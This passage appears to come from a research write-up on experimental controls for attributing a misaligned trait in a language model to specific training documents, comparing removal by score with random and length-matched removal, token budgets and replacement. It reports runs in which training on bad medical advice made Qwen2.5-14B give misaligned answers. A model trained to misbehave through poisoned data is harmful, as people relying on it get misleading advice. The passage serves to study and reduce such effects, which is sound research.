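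$$p_{\text{random}}-p_{\text{ranked}}=(p_{\text{random}}-p_{\text{matched}})+(p_{\text{matched}}-p_{\text{ranked}}).$$

Suppose the trait's rate is 45% after random removal, 43% after length-matched removal and 40% after removal by score. Of the five-point gap between random removal and removal by score, two points come from the lengths of the removed documents and three from the choice of documents within each length. The two-point difference isn't necessarily bias, because short documents may really have contributed more to the trait. The three-point difference is the evidence that the score captures something other than length.

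The length-matched documents should come from the same sources as the originals, since the earlier control by Su and colleagues changed length and source together. Matching lengths can change a conclusion. Epifano reports that when Rao and others matched response lengths, a misaligned model's apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared. Random removal is also an important baseline. Epifano reports that Lee and others removed top-ranked documents for seven behaviours of OLMo 3, and that for six of them this worked no better than removing random documents.

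Removing equal numbers of documents can mean removing very different amounts of text. In a set of 10,000 documents averaging 100 tokens, if one ranking's top 2,000 average 20 tokens and another's average 250, removing the first list cuts 4% of the tokens and removing the second cuts 50%. In a run that averages the loss within each document, both lists have roughly a fifth of the training weight, so the comparison is fair. In a run that weights all tokens equally, the second list has over twelve times the weight of the first.

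The test should therefore have two versions, one that removes each ranking's top 2,000 documents and one that removes documents from the top of each ranking until they total 200,000 tokens. The version that matches how the training run aggregates loss comes closer to comparing equal amounts of influence, while the other shows whether the result depends on the budget.

The length of the retraining run also matters. Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining documents so that every model received the same number of updates, and their results hardly changed. This does not equalise the number of response tokens, which would need a separate control if the removed documents were unusually short or long.

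Replacing documents avoids part of this problem. Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chats. He then either deleted a random quarter of the bad advice or replaced it with corrected answers to the same prompts, each within about 25% of the original's length. Every run had the same number of training steps. Misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 19.5% after replacement. After deletion they fell to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from zero with three runs.

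Replacement keeps the prompts, the number of documents and, approximately, the lengths the same. But it measures the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice, so it isn't a substitute for a removal test. When Epifano deleted the same quarter and added correct answers to new medical prompts, the rate was 23.1%, which suggests that part of the improvement came from having more good advice. To compare rankings, a researcher could replace each ranking's top documents under the same length limit and see which replacement reduces the trait most.

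Finally, the length of the retrained model's answers can affect the measured trait rate. A model trained mostly on short responses may write short answers, and a judge may rate a one-word answer differently from a paragraph with the same meaning. Reporting answer lengths alongside the trait rate, and comparing the rate among answers of similar length, would help distinguish a change in the trait from a change in answer length.
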